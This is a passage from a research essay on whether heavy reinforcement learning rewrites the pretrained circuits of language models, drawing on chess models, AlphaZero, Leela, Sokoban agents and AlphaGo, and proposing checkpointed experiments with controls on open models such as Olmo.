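This is good evidence against simple ossification in the range the study covered. But a higher $B$ doesn't necessarily mean the weights were easier to change. Suppose RL multiplies every model's odds of success by $e$, about 2.7. A model that solves 1% of puzzles would then solve 2.7%, while one that solves 10% would solve 23%. The stronger model gains almost eight times as many percentage points from the same change in odds. It also gets more useful feedback, because more of its groups of rollouts contain a success. Longer-pretrained models may therefore improve faster just because they start with better responses.

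The study's training runs may also have been too short for plasticity loss to appear. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula predicts that the decline starts at about 70 billion tokens for a 20-million-parameter model, while the chess models were trained on at most 52 billion. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it predicts a start at 1.8 trillion tokens, nine times as many as the mathematics model received. Both comparisons are rough, particularly the one between chess moves and ordinary text. Still, pretraining could help RL at first and hurt it much later, just as the other languages first helped and then hurt the learning of Vietnamese.

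The chess study covers an unusually large amount of RL. RL compute ranged up to about $10^{20}$ operations, more than the largest pretraining budget of $6.5\times10^{19}$, so at least one run must have used more compute for RL than for pretraining. The best split between the two also shifted toward RL as the total budget grew. In the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL rose from 5% to 32% of total compute, which is equivalent to about 5% to 47% of pretraining compute.

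None of this shows whether RL rewrote the models' mechanisms, because the researchers analyzed which moves the models preferred and what they wrote before moving, but didn't trace any circuits. Raising the SFT model's move probabilities to a power, as in Karan and Du's sampling method, matched the effect of RL only moderately well, and the best power varied from position to position. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three choices. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored.

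The written reasoning also changed unevenly. The models considered more and better alternatives but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. RL could have produced these changes by strengthening the circuits that propose moves, changing when the model uses them, or building new ones. The researchers have released models from the project, so others may be able to check which of these happened.

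### Three outcomes that look like resistance

People may say that pretrained structure resisted RL when a mechanism survived because it worked, when the network couldn't learn anything new, or when RL damaged an old skill and put nothing in its place. These outcomes have different implications for RL at the scale of pretraining, and researchers need more than one test to tell them apart.

| Outcome | Old skill after RL | Learning of new tasks | Effect of disabling the old circuit |
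|---|---|---|---|
| Old mechanism kept because it works | Intact | Normal | Breaks the old skill |
| New learning blocked | Mostly intact | Slow or absent | Breaks the old skill |
| Old skill damaged without replacement | Worse | Often normal | Small, since the circuit already works poorly |

A pretrained mechanism that persists because it works could survive even if RL used as much compute as pretraining, apart from slow drift or weight decay, because outcome rewards put no pressure on it regardless of the amount of compute. But it could lose this protection if developers began to reward something else, such as shorter answers. In the chess results, the models with the most pretraining also improved fastest, which fits this explanation better than the idea that pretraining blocks later learning.

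If pretraining blocked new learning, its mechanisms would survive RL on the scale of pretraining, but much of the RL compute would be wasted. Developers would presumably notice that scores had stopped rising and try to restore the model's plasticity. The method they chose could then determine which mechanisms survive. Averaging the weights with the base model's would bring back some of the pretrained structure, while reinitializing little-used units could erase mechanisms for uncommon tasks, even if those mechanisms had survived the RL itself.

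Damage without replacement is easy to mistake for reorganization. In both cases, a probe fitted to the base model may stop working, and disabling the old circuit may have little effect. But the model can still do the task after reorganization, and does it worse after damage. The loss of correct solutions that Nguyen and colleagues observed is probably the clearest example of damage in RLVR, although they measured behavior and not circuits. At parity, we should expect damage mainly in skills that the RL problems rarely exercise, because losing those skills would reduce reward only slightly.

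## What systems trained by reinforcement learning from scratch suggest

Some game-playing networks started from random weights and learned entirely through RL. Because they had no pretrained mechanisms, they can show what heavy RL can build, but not whether it would replace something that already worked. Researchers have most closely studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

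### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to look ahead. It follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and updates its scores for the moves that led there. In the training runs that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the search did this 800 times before each move.

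The share of these simulations that went through each move becomes a training target. The network learns to match this target and to predict who won:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log p(a)+(z-v)^2+\text{regularization}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $\pi(a)$ is the search's. The predicted result is $v$, and the actual result $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 2%, but 400 of the 800 simulations go through it. The target is then 50%, and training makes the move more likely even if AlphaZero played a different move. GRPO could reinforce the move only if the model had sampled it.

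Each run trained for a million steps with 4,096 positions per step, or about 4.1 billion positions, counting repeats. Every 1,000 steps, the latest network replaced the one used to generate self-play games. The training data therefore changed along with the model, as in RLVR. But every position came with a target for all the legal moves, while RLVR usually gives a single number for a whole rollout.

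### Human concepts without human games

For the journal version of that study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network represents the concepts that human chess players use, although it had never seen a human game. They scored positions from 100,000 recorded human games for many concepts. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from the formula that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe on each of the network's 20 main blocks, and repeated this at checkpoints throughout AlphaZero's training.

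Most concepts were hard to read from the network until around step 32,000. After that, probe accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first ten blocks and leveled off in later blocks. From step 64,000 on, probes at the tenth block explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The network's evaluation of a position depended on material, the value of each side's pieces, before it depended much on king safety or mobility. By step 128,000, the relative values it gave the pieces were close to those that chess players use. The probes did poorly on some concepts, especially ones about pawns, possibly because each probe could use only a few activations.

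A second AlphaZero run from different random weights developed much the same concepts at much the same times, but networks with similar concepts can evidently make opposite decisions. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard chess opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred the alternative.

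This consistency makes it harder to test whether mechanisms survive RL. If learning to play chess well leads networks to represent material and king safety, RL could replace one representation of material with another, and a newly trained probe would still find the concept. Researchers would have to apply a probe trained before RL, unchanged, or disable the original circuit to tell whether the original representation had survived.

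AlphaZero is also a counterexample to the inference that training preserves a network's mechanisms if it sharpens the network's outputs. McGrath and colleagues found that before training, the network spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, with an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the average entropy was 2.86 bits. Training had concentrated probability on first moves the network could already play, but it had also built nearly all of the network's chess knowledge. This example doesn't count against the claim that RLVR sharpens a base model's outputs.

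After about step 100,000 of AlphaZero's long RL run, linear probes became less accurate at recovering Stockfish's material score from the network's later blocks. They also became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's threats score as AlphaZero got stronger. Continued RL apparently altered representations that earlier RL had built, which slightly favors the reorganization view. But the network may have kept the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or its evaluations may have diverged from Stockfish's formula. The learning rate also fell tenfold at step 100,000, so the timing doesn't show that more RL by itself caused the change. The probes also don't establish that the network used either concept.

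### Concepts missing from human games

AlphaZero may also have concepts that human players lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) compared the network's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games with those on positions from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human games. The positions from AlphaZero's games weren't themselves more varied by the same measure.

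To find individual concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero from different points in training disagreed about the best move. They looked for directions in the activations that were stronger along the line of play the search chose than along lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games accounted for them too well, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

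Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
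| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Any set of whole-number changes that fits those counts gives a standard error of at least about 0.32 across concepts. The gain is probably still real, but the study had no control group that studied ordinary AlphaZero puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general.

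The concepts seem to be mostly familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then planned to retreat it to the same square. The weakness allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later for a long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are both standard ideas, but players rarely give up a queen for a slow positional gain. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently didn't learn, in which AlphaZero put space and active pieces ahead of material and the king's safety.

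This pattern fits the orchestration view but is only weak evidence for it. The familiar parts are human ideas about chess, and nobody showed that they were also circuits AlphaZero had learned earlier and was now combining. The researchers also selected concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which might have excluded any that required a completely new circuit.

### Circuits that look ahead

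In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on the network behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. They turned off the engine's tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They then changed each position slightly, in a way that altered Leela's answer but had little effect on the weaker network's. Finally, they ran Leela on the original position and replaced one square's hidden state with that square's hidden state from the altered position.

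The network's choice of move depended unusually heavily on the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's hidden state at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential unrelated square lowered the log odds by only 0.55. An attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the future move's square to the immediate move's square, and setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified where the future move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

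This is good causal evidence of look-ahead, at least on difficult puzzles that Leela solves. But it isn't evidence that RL built the circuit, because this version of Leela learned through supervised training on search results from an earlier model, according to the paper's appendix. AlphaZero's network also learns to match search results, so it might develop similar circuits, but the Leela experiment hardly favors any of the three views about RL. A network that has a look-ahead circuit also may not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess network.

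Agents trained to play Sokoban provide better evidence about RL. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents learned by model-free RL, so they had no tree search or built-in simulator to plan with. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in one agent's activations and showed that changing these plans changed what the agent did. The agent began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computation. Its planning resembled a search that works forward and backward at once.

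In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before committing to a push. Training encouraged this behavior. Extra time helps even without the walking. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites earlier work in which showing such an agent the first position ten times raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%.

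RL therefore built a planner and also taught the network to give the planner more time. One premise of the reorganization view is that outcome training can produce new circuits with causal effects on behavior. There is otherwise little evidence for this premise, and these agents support it much more strongly than the Leela result does, because they had no search results to imitate. But the circling also fits the orchestration view, since a network that already had a planner could learn to circle without changing the planner.

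### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, is the nearest parallel to RL on a pretrained language model. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved through RL by playing against earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and was trained without human games. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the study of chess language models, notes that self-play alone led to stronger policies.

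In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The two programs also differed in architecture and training method, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of human games. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it started from human games but used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It lost to a larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. If RL had erased every effect of starting from human games, we might expect the two to win about equally often. But Master also used hand-designed inputs, so its loss is only slight evidence that early training has lasting effects.

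DeepMind trained another network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate human experts, and it predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. Yet AlphaZero rediscovered many human choices in chess. McGrath and colleagues report that between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, it began to put 80% of its probability on four popular replies to White's most common first move. Agreement with human moves can therefore come from the game itself and doesn't prove that a network learned anything from human data.

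The original AlphaGo had an early version of the trade-off that Yue and colleagues found in language models. Its RL-trained network won more than 80% of games against the supervised network it started from, but the supervised network worked better inside the tree search. DeepMind suggested this was because people choose a more varied set of promising moves, while RL optimizes for the single best one. This is moderate evidence for the sharpening view of outputs, but hardly any evidence that the view holds for mechanisms.

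No one tested whether mechanisms persisted in AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero. The question doesn't arise for AlphaGo Zero, which had no training before RL. AlphaGo's playing strength doesn't show whether the supervised network's circuits survived RL.

### How far the analogy goes

RL at the scale of pretraining would differ from these systems in what the network starts with, what feedback it gets and what it has to know.

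| | AlphaZero | Sokoban agents | Language model at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights | Pretrained on trillions of tokens |
| Main feedback | Search probabilities for every move, plus the result | Rewards from the game | Usually one reward per rollout |
| Search during training | 800 simulations per move | None | Usually none |
| Domain | One game with fixed rules | One game with fixed rules | Open-ended text, often with tools |

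The starting point matters most, because a network with no planner can earn more reward by building one, while a language model that can already plan a little may earn the same reward by strengthening the circuits it has. All the findings from AlphaZero and the Sokoban agents are therefore consistent with both the sharpening view and the orchestration view, since these views predict reuse only in networks that already have something to reuse.

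For this reason, the findings should shift estimates only slightly toward reorganization. If a reader gives reorganization a 30% chance under RL on the scale of pretraining, and considers these results 1.2 times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong, the estimate should rise to about 34%. The factor of 1.2 is a guess, but a much larger one would require evidence from a network that already had pretrained mechanisms for RL to replace.

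AlphaZero's feedback was also unusually good for building new structure. The search could find a strong move to which the network gave a low probability and immediately make it a training target. Self-play also kept the difficulty suitable, since the opponent was always about as strong as AlphaZero. Ordinary GRPO gives a language model neither kind of help when it fails every attempt at a problem. The Sokoban agents show that planning circuits can form without search targets, but their puzzles offered only a handful of actions at each step. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* cites the enormous number of actions available to a language model as one reason RL from random weights isn't yet practical for language models.

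Finally, the rules of a game determine which moves are legal and who wins, so AlphaZero could generate all the training data it needed. Most of what a language model knows, such as the meanings of words and facts about the world, can't be learned from whether its answers to mathematics problems are correct. RL also depends on some of this knowledge, because the model has to read a problem before it can solve it. There is therefore reason to expect many language circuits to survive even very heavy RL. If RL does build replacements, they are more likely to appear in tasks that resemble these games, with fixed rules, exact checking and far more practice than the pretraining text provided.

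## What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could answer the question more directly by using causal tests to find mechanisms in one base model, then repeating those tests while training the model with RL until the RL had used as much compute as pretraining. AlphaZero had no pretrained mechanisms for RL to keep or replace, and the short RL runs on language models didn't reach that scale.

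### Choosing mechanisms before training

Researchers should choose which mechanisms to track before RL starts. Otherwise they could search the trained model for whatever still resembles the base model and report only that. Edge attribution patching is one quick way to find candidate circuits, using gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, as *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. Researchers can then confirm the candidates with ablation and patching.

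The study should include mechanisms on which the views disagree. If RL reorganizes computation, it should mostly replace mechanisms that often fail on tasks the model practices. The study therefore needs both reliable and unreliable mechanisms, for tasks that RL trains and for tasks that it doesn't. The mechanism for two-digit addition could be the reliable example in mathematics. Testing factual recall could reveal damage to skills that RL rarely uses.

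A few mechanisms wouldn't be enough. If researchers tested 20 and all of them survived, the 95% upper bound on the share that RL had replaced would still be

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx14\%$$

This assumes the 20 circuits are a random sample, but researchers would probably choose circuits that are easy to find, and those may also be unusually durable.

For each mechanism, the researchers would write down a numerical prediction. They might find, for example, that replacing the hidden state for 3 in "3 + 4" with the one for 5 makes the base model answer 9 in 90% of cases. They would then repeat the same replacement at every checkpoint.

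Researchers should also use the same grader and try the same range of steering strengths at every checkpoint. Du and colleagues first concluded that steering was ineffective or harmful because they had used excessive strengths and a grader that ignored formatting. In their later test, doubling the most effective strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. A strength that works in the base model might fail at a later checkpoint just because the activations have a different scale.

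### The training run and its controls

The cleanest run would apply RL directly to the base model, with a constant recipe and a weak KL penalty or none. The table shows what this would take for a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 200 billion tokens, with 1,024 rollouts per step and 2,000 tokens per rollout.

| RL compute share | Rollout tokens | Rollouts | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150 million | 75,000 | 73 |
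| 1% | 1.5 billion | 750,000 | 732 |
| 10% | 15 billion | 7.5 million | 7,324 |
| 100% | 150 billion | 75 million | 73,242 |

Spacing the checkpoints by tenfold increases in RL compute suits this experiment because some changes happen early. The researchers should also record steps, rollouts and KL divergence at each checkpoint, since compute may be the wrong measure of how much RL has changed the model.

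The first tests should use the checkpoint from immediately before RL, after any mid-training (continued pretraining on more selective data). *ReMiT* (2026) reports that the gap between a base model's token probabilities and those of its RL-trained successor narrows substantially after mid-training.

Three controls would help to identify the cause of any change:

- **Continued pretraining.** The same base model trains on ordinary text for as many steps and at the same learning rate. A batch of about 2.7 million tokens per step would also match the compute. If the old circuits weaken just as much in this run, ordinary drift could explain the change.
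- **Distillation.** The base model learns by SFT from the final RL model's responses. If the two models behave alike but only one still depends on the old circuits, similar behavior isn't enough to determine the mechanism.
- **A second seed.** The same RL run starts again with different random sampling. If only one of the two runs replaces a circuit, heavy RL makes replacement possible but not inevitable.

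The second seed matters because RL runs can find different solutions. Wu and colleagues found nearly orthogonal weight updates in separately trained models. Du and colleagues compared the features that changed most under two RL algorithms and found an overlap of 0.61 for suppressed features but only 0.28 for amplified ones, where 1 means identical sets. Two seeds of one algorithm would presumably agree more than two algorithms do, but they may not agree completely.

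### What each view predicts

The predictions below are for tasks that the model practices during RL, at shares up to parity.

| View | Representations | Circuits | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Probes fitted to the base model keep working | Disabling an old circuit still breaks the behavior | The model uses procedures that the base model already used occasionally |
| Orchestration | Probes fitted to the base model keep working | Disabling an old circuit still breaks every procedure that needs it | The model combines old operations in ways that practically never appear in base-model samples |
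| Reorganization | Old probes increasingly fail on some tasks, although new probes may succeed | Disabling some old circuits matters less and less, while the intact model performs well | Procedures increasingly depend on operations that the base model lacked |

Sharpening and orchestration differ only in the last column, so ablations alone can't distinguish them. Researchers could sample the base model 10,000 times per problem and sort the solutions by procedure. If the RL run spread its 75 million rollouts over 100,000 problems, it would make 750 attempts at each, far fewer than the 10,000 samples. A procedure that the final model used routinely but that never appeared in those samples would be strong evidence against the simple sharpening view. Researchers could then patch an intermediate result to test whether the new procedure still used the old operations.

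### Three hypothetical results

Suppose the researchers also build a hybrid of the base and RL-trained models at each checkpoint, as Venhoff and colleagues did, and measure how much of the gap between the two it recovers on the same problems every time. These numbers are invented:

| Hypothetical pattern | 0.1% share | 1% share | 10% share | 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 76% | 74% | 77% | 75% |
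| Steady decline | 76% | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Drop at one share | 76% | 75% | 74% | 40% |

A flat result would suggest that the base model's operations are still enough for most of what RL adds, even when RL matches pretraining in scale. It would fit both sharpening and orchestration. But the hybrid runs on the base model's circuits, so the result wouldn't show that the RL-trained model still uses them. Researchers could conclude that the mechanisms persisted only if ablations showed that the RL-trained model also relies on those circuits.

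A steady decline would mean that base-model research becomes less informative as RL grows, and researchers could use the trend to estimate roughly how much to discount it. Extending the line to ten times parity gives 28%, though the trend might not stay linear. The decline would support reorganization only if disabling the old circuits also had less effect while the intact model still did the task. Otherwise, the steering method might just be too crude for the longer procedures of later checkpoints. To check this, researchers could compare vectors fitted once, at the 0.1% checkpoint, with vectors refitted at each checkpoint. If only the vectors fitted once got worse, the base model could still perform the later operations.

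A sudden drop would be the worst result for anyone extrapolating from light RL, because they couldn't have predicted it from the first three checkpoints. Before calling it a threshold, researchers should check that nothing in the recipe, such as the maximum response length, changed at that point. They should also repeat the run with a different batch size. If the drop then occurred after the same number of steps but at a different compute share, compute wouldn't determine when it happens.

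Recovery is also a noisy measure when RL has added little. If the gap is 10 points and accuracies are near 60%, recovery has a standard error of about 20 percentage points on a test of 1,000 problems and about 6 on a test of 10,000. Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of steering vectors per model and kept the best on separate validation problems. A repeated study should report all three sets, since their spread would show how much of a change could be noise.

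How many seeds would distinguish the patterns? Assume that all sources of noise together give each measurement a standard deviation of 8 points. With $n$ seeds and four checkpoints a factor of ten apart, the estimated change per tenfold increase in RL has a standard error of

$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{5n}}$$

One seed would be enough to detect the 12-point decline in the table if researchers already knew the noise level, but measuring the noise takes more than one run. Detecting a 4-point decline with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about seven seeds.

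Researchers can tell a steady decline from a drop by subtracting the average of the two outer checkpoints from the average of the two middle ones. The expected result is zero for a steady decline and 16.5 points for a drop. Using two seeds reduces the standard error to 5.7 points, which is just about enough to tell them apart.

Four checkpoints still can't show whether recovery fell suddenly or gradually between the 10% and 100% shares. Adding checkpoints at 18%, 32% and 56% would help. A gradual fall would spread the 34-point drop over four intervals, averaging 8.5 points each, while a sudden one would put nearly all of it in a single interval. With three seeds, the difference between neighboring checkpoints has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the two would be fairly easy to tell apart. Seven checkpoints and three seeds are therefore a reasonable minimum for large effects. Adding a checkpoint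 requires little more than storage and testing, while adding a seed requires another full run.

### How the tests could mislead

A base-model SAE can miss new structure, so researchers should train one SAE on all the checkpoints together, as in Du and colleagues' Fixed-SAE Track. They could also train an SAE on the base model alone and measure how much of the later checkpoints' activations it leaves unexplained. An increase over training would be a sign of new structure, although ordinary drift could also cause it.

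The SAE's training text also matters. Nagar and Tan used general web text instead of tic-tac-toe positions because earlier work had found that SAEs trained on narrow data can reflect the data more than the model. But general text may contain few examples of a feature learned through RL on one task, so it would be safer to train one SAE on general text and another on data from the task.

A feature can drop off a list of the most important ones and still be in the model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found much more turnover among top-ranked features between neighboring RL checkpoints than between SFT checkpoints. Turnover can also come from the SAE itself. Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding that only about 30% of features match when a large SAE is retrained from a different random seed. Researchers should therefore measure the turnover between two nearby checkpoints,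 and between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, before interpreting the turnover between the base model and the final one.

Probe results also need a behavioral check. Nagar and Tan's models answered with ordinary moves on tic-tac-toe boards that no legal game can reach, even though probes perfectly distinguished those boards from legal ones.

Backup circuits make ablations harder to interpret. Suppose RL builds a new addition circuit and the old one remains as a backup. The model's addition accuracy might be 95% when intact, 93% without the old circuit, 91% without the new one, and 20% without both. Each circuit would look dispensable if researchers disabled it alone. They would have to search for circuits again after RL, then disable the old and new ones separately and together.

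This would show that either circuit can compute the sum, but not which one normally does. To find out, researchers could make the old circuit compute a different sum and leave the rest of the network alone. If the model's answer changes to that sum, the old circuit still determines the answer. This method is probably less likely than ablation to activate a backup, because the old circuit still produces a normal-looking result.

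The tests also have to target the same heads and MLPs before and after reinforcement learning. *Mechanism Shift* notes that similar circuits, such as the induction heads that continue repeated patterns, recur even across models of different sizes, so finding a similar circuit after reinforcement learning would not by itself show that the original survived.

Results from an experiment that applies only RL after pretraining might not transfer to commercial models, whose developers mix RL with SFT, distillation and continued pretraining. Researchers could add these stages to the same small model one at a time, saving a checkpoint before and after each. This would take many more runs, so it makes sense to start with RL alone.

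### What researchers could test now

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released some of the most useful language models for studying this question. The Olmo 3 models come with their training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' newsletter post *Olmo 3*. The technical report, also titled *Olmo 3* (2025), covers pretraining, mid-training and several kinds of post-training, including RL-Zero, which applies RL directly to the base model. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* and the European Open Source AI Index's *Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code* describe two RL-Zero models, one for mathematics and one for programming.

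RL-Zero closely matches the proposed design except in scale. The base model's pretraining dataset has about 6 trillion tokens, judging by its name, so RL would need about 45 billion rollout tokens to reach 1% of pretraining's scale and 4.5 trillion to match it.

Ai2 later extended the RL training of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to produce Olmo 3.1 32B Think. According to VentureBeat, the new version gained at least 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Comparing the two versions would show what additional RL does to a fairly large model. For models that combine several kinds of training, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises checkpoints from every major stage of training a mixture-of-experts model, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active.

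| Open models | What researchers could test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo RL-Zero, 7B | Base circuits before and after RL without SFT | Parity would take trillions of rollout tokens |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think, 32B | Effects of extending RL | Earlier SFT and preference training |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | Ablations in models for which hybrids already exist | Studies so far compare only base and final models |
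| EvoLM, 1B and 4B | Circuits at successive PPO checkpoints | Small models |
| Instella-MoE, 16B | Changes at each training stage | Several methods precede RL |
| Chess models, 5M to 1B | The full design up to parity | One game with an 81-token vocabulary |

Researchers should check how many checkpoints each project saved during its RL runs, because a release can cover every training stage but include only the final checkpoint from each. Wu and colleagues have already used EvoLM's PPO checkpoints to track update sparsity, so someone could repeat causal tests across the same checkpoints without training anything.

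The chess models from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* are probably the best place to try the full design. That study already reached parity in at least one run, so it mainly lacks causal tests of circuits. Mechanisms are also easier to define in chess because the sequence of moves determines where every piece stands. Researchers could change the model's representation of one piece and calculate exactly which moves should become legal or illegal.

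Parity is cheap in this setting. Each RL step used 256 puzzles with eight rollouts each, plus a reference model for the KL penalty. If a rollout and its prompt have about 1,000 tokens in total, one step takes as much compute as pretraining on 3.4 million tokens:

$$\frac{10N\times256\times8\times1{,}000}{6N}\approx3.4\ \text{million}$$

A model pretrained on 10 billion tokens would then reach parity after about 2,900 steps. The reported figure for a 50-million-parameter model is about 160 H200 GPU-hours for 2,000 steps, so one parity run would take roughly 235 GPU-hours. Three seeds would take about 700, which many university groups could afford.

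Because these models go through SFT before RL, researchers would have to test checkpoints from before and after SFT. They should also expect some mechanisms to be specific to chess. According to the study, chess reasoning isn't entangled with world knowledge or fluency, while a language model may use the same circuit for many purposes.

The next step would be to train the 1-billion-parameter language model from the design above, which would test mechanisms such as addition and entity tracking in a model trained on natural language. If A100 chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training and a quarter of that when generating text, pretraining would take about 2,700 GPU-hours and one RL run to parity would take about 4,700 more. With three seeds and the controls, the total would probably be over 20,000 GPU-hours, which is expensive for most academic groups but very little for a large laboratory.

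### What laboratories would have to release

Even a clear result at 1 billion parameters would leave doubt about the largest models. To address that doubt, a laboratory would have to release one such model's weights from just before RL, from several points during it, and from the end. It would also have to disclose how many tokens and operations each stage used, the learning rate, the batch size and any resets of the KL penalty. The weights should be in the most precise format available, since rounding can hide small changes.

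Cursor could make an especially useful release, because Composer 2 and 2.5 start from a public checkpoint and may have used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The checkpoint from just before RL would be the most useful.

A laboratory that wants to keep its weights private could accept a fixed set of tests from outside researchers, run them on its internal checkpoints, and publish all the results. The researchers would need access to the pre-RL checkpoint to find its circuits, or would have to rely on the laboratory to find them. The researchers should choose the tasks, interventions and pass criteria before anyone sees results from the later checkpoints, so that the laboratory can't report only the mechanisms that survived.
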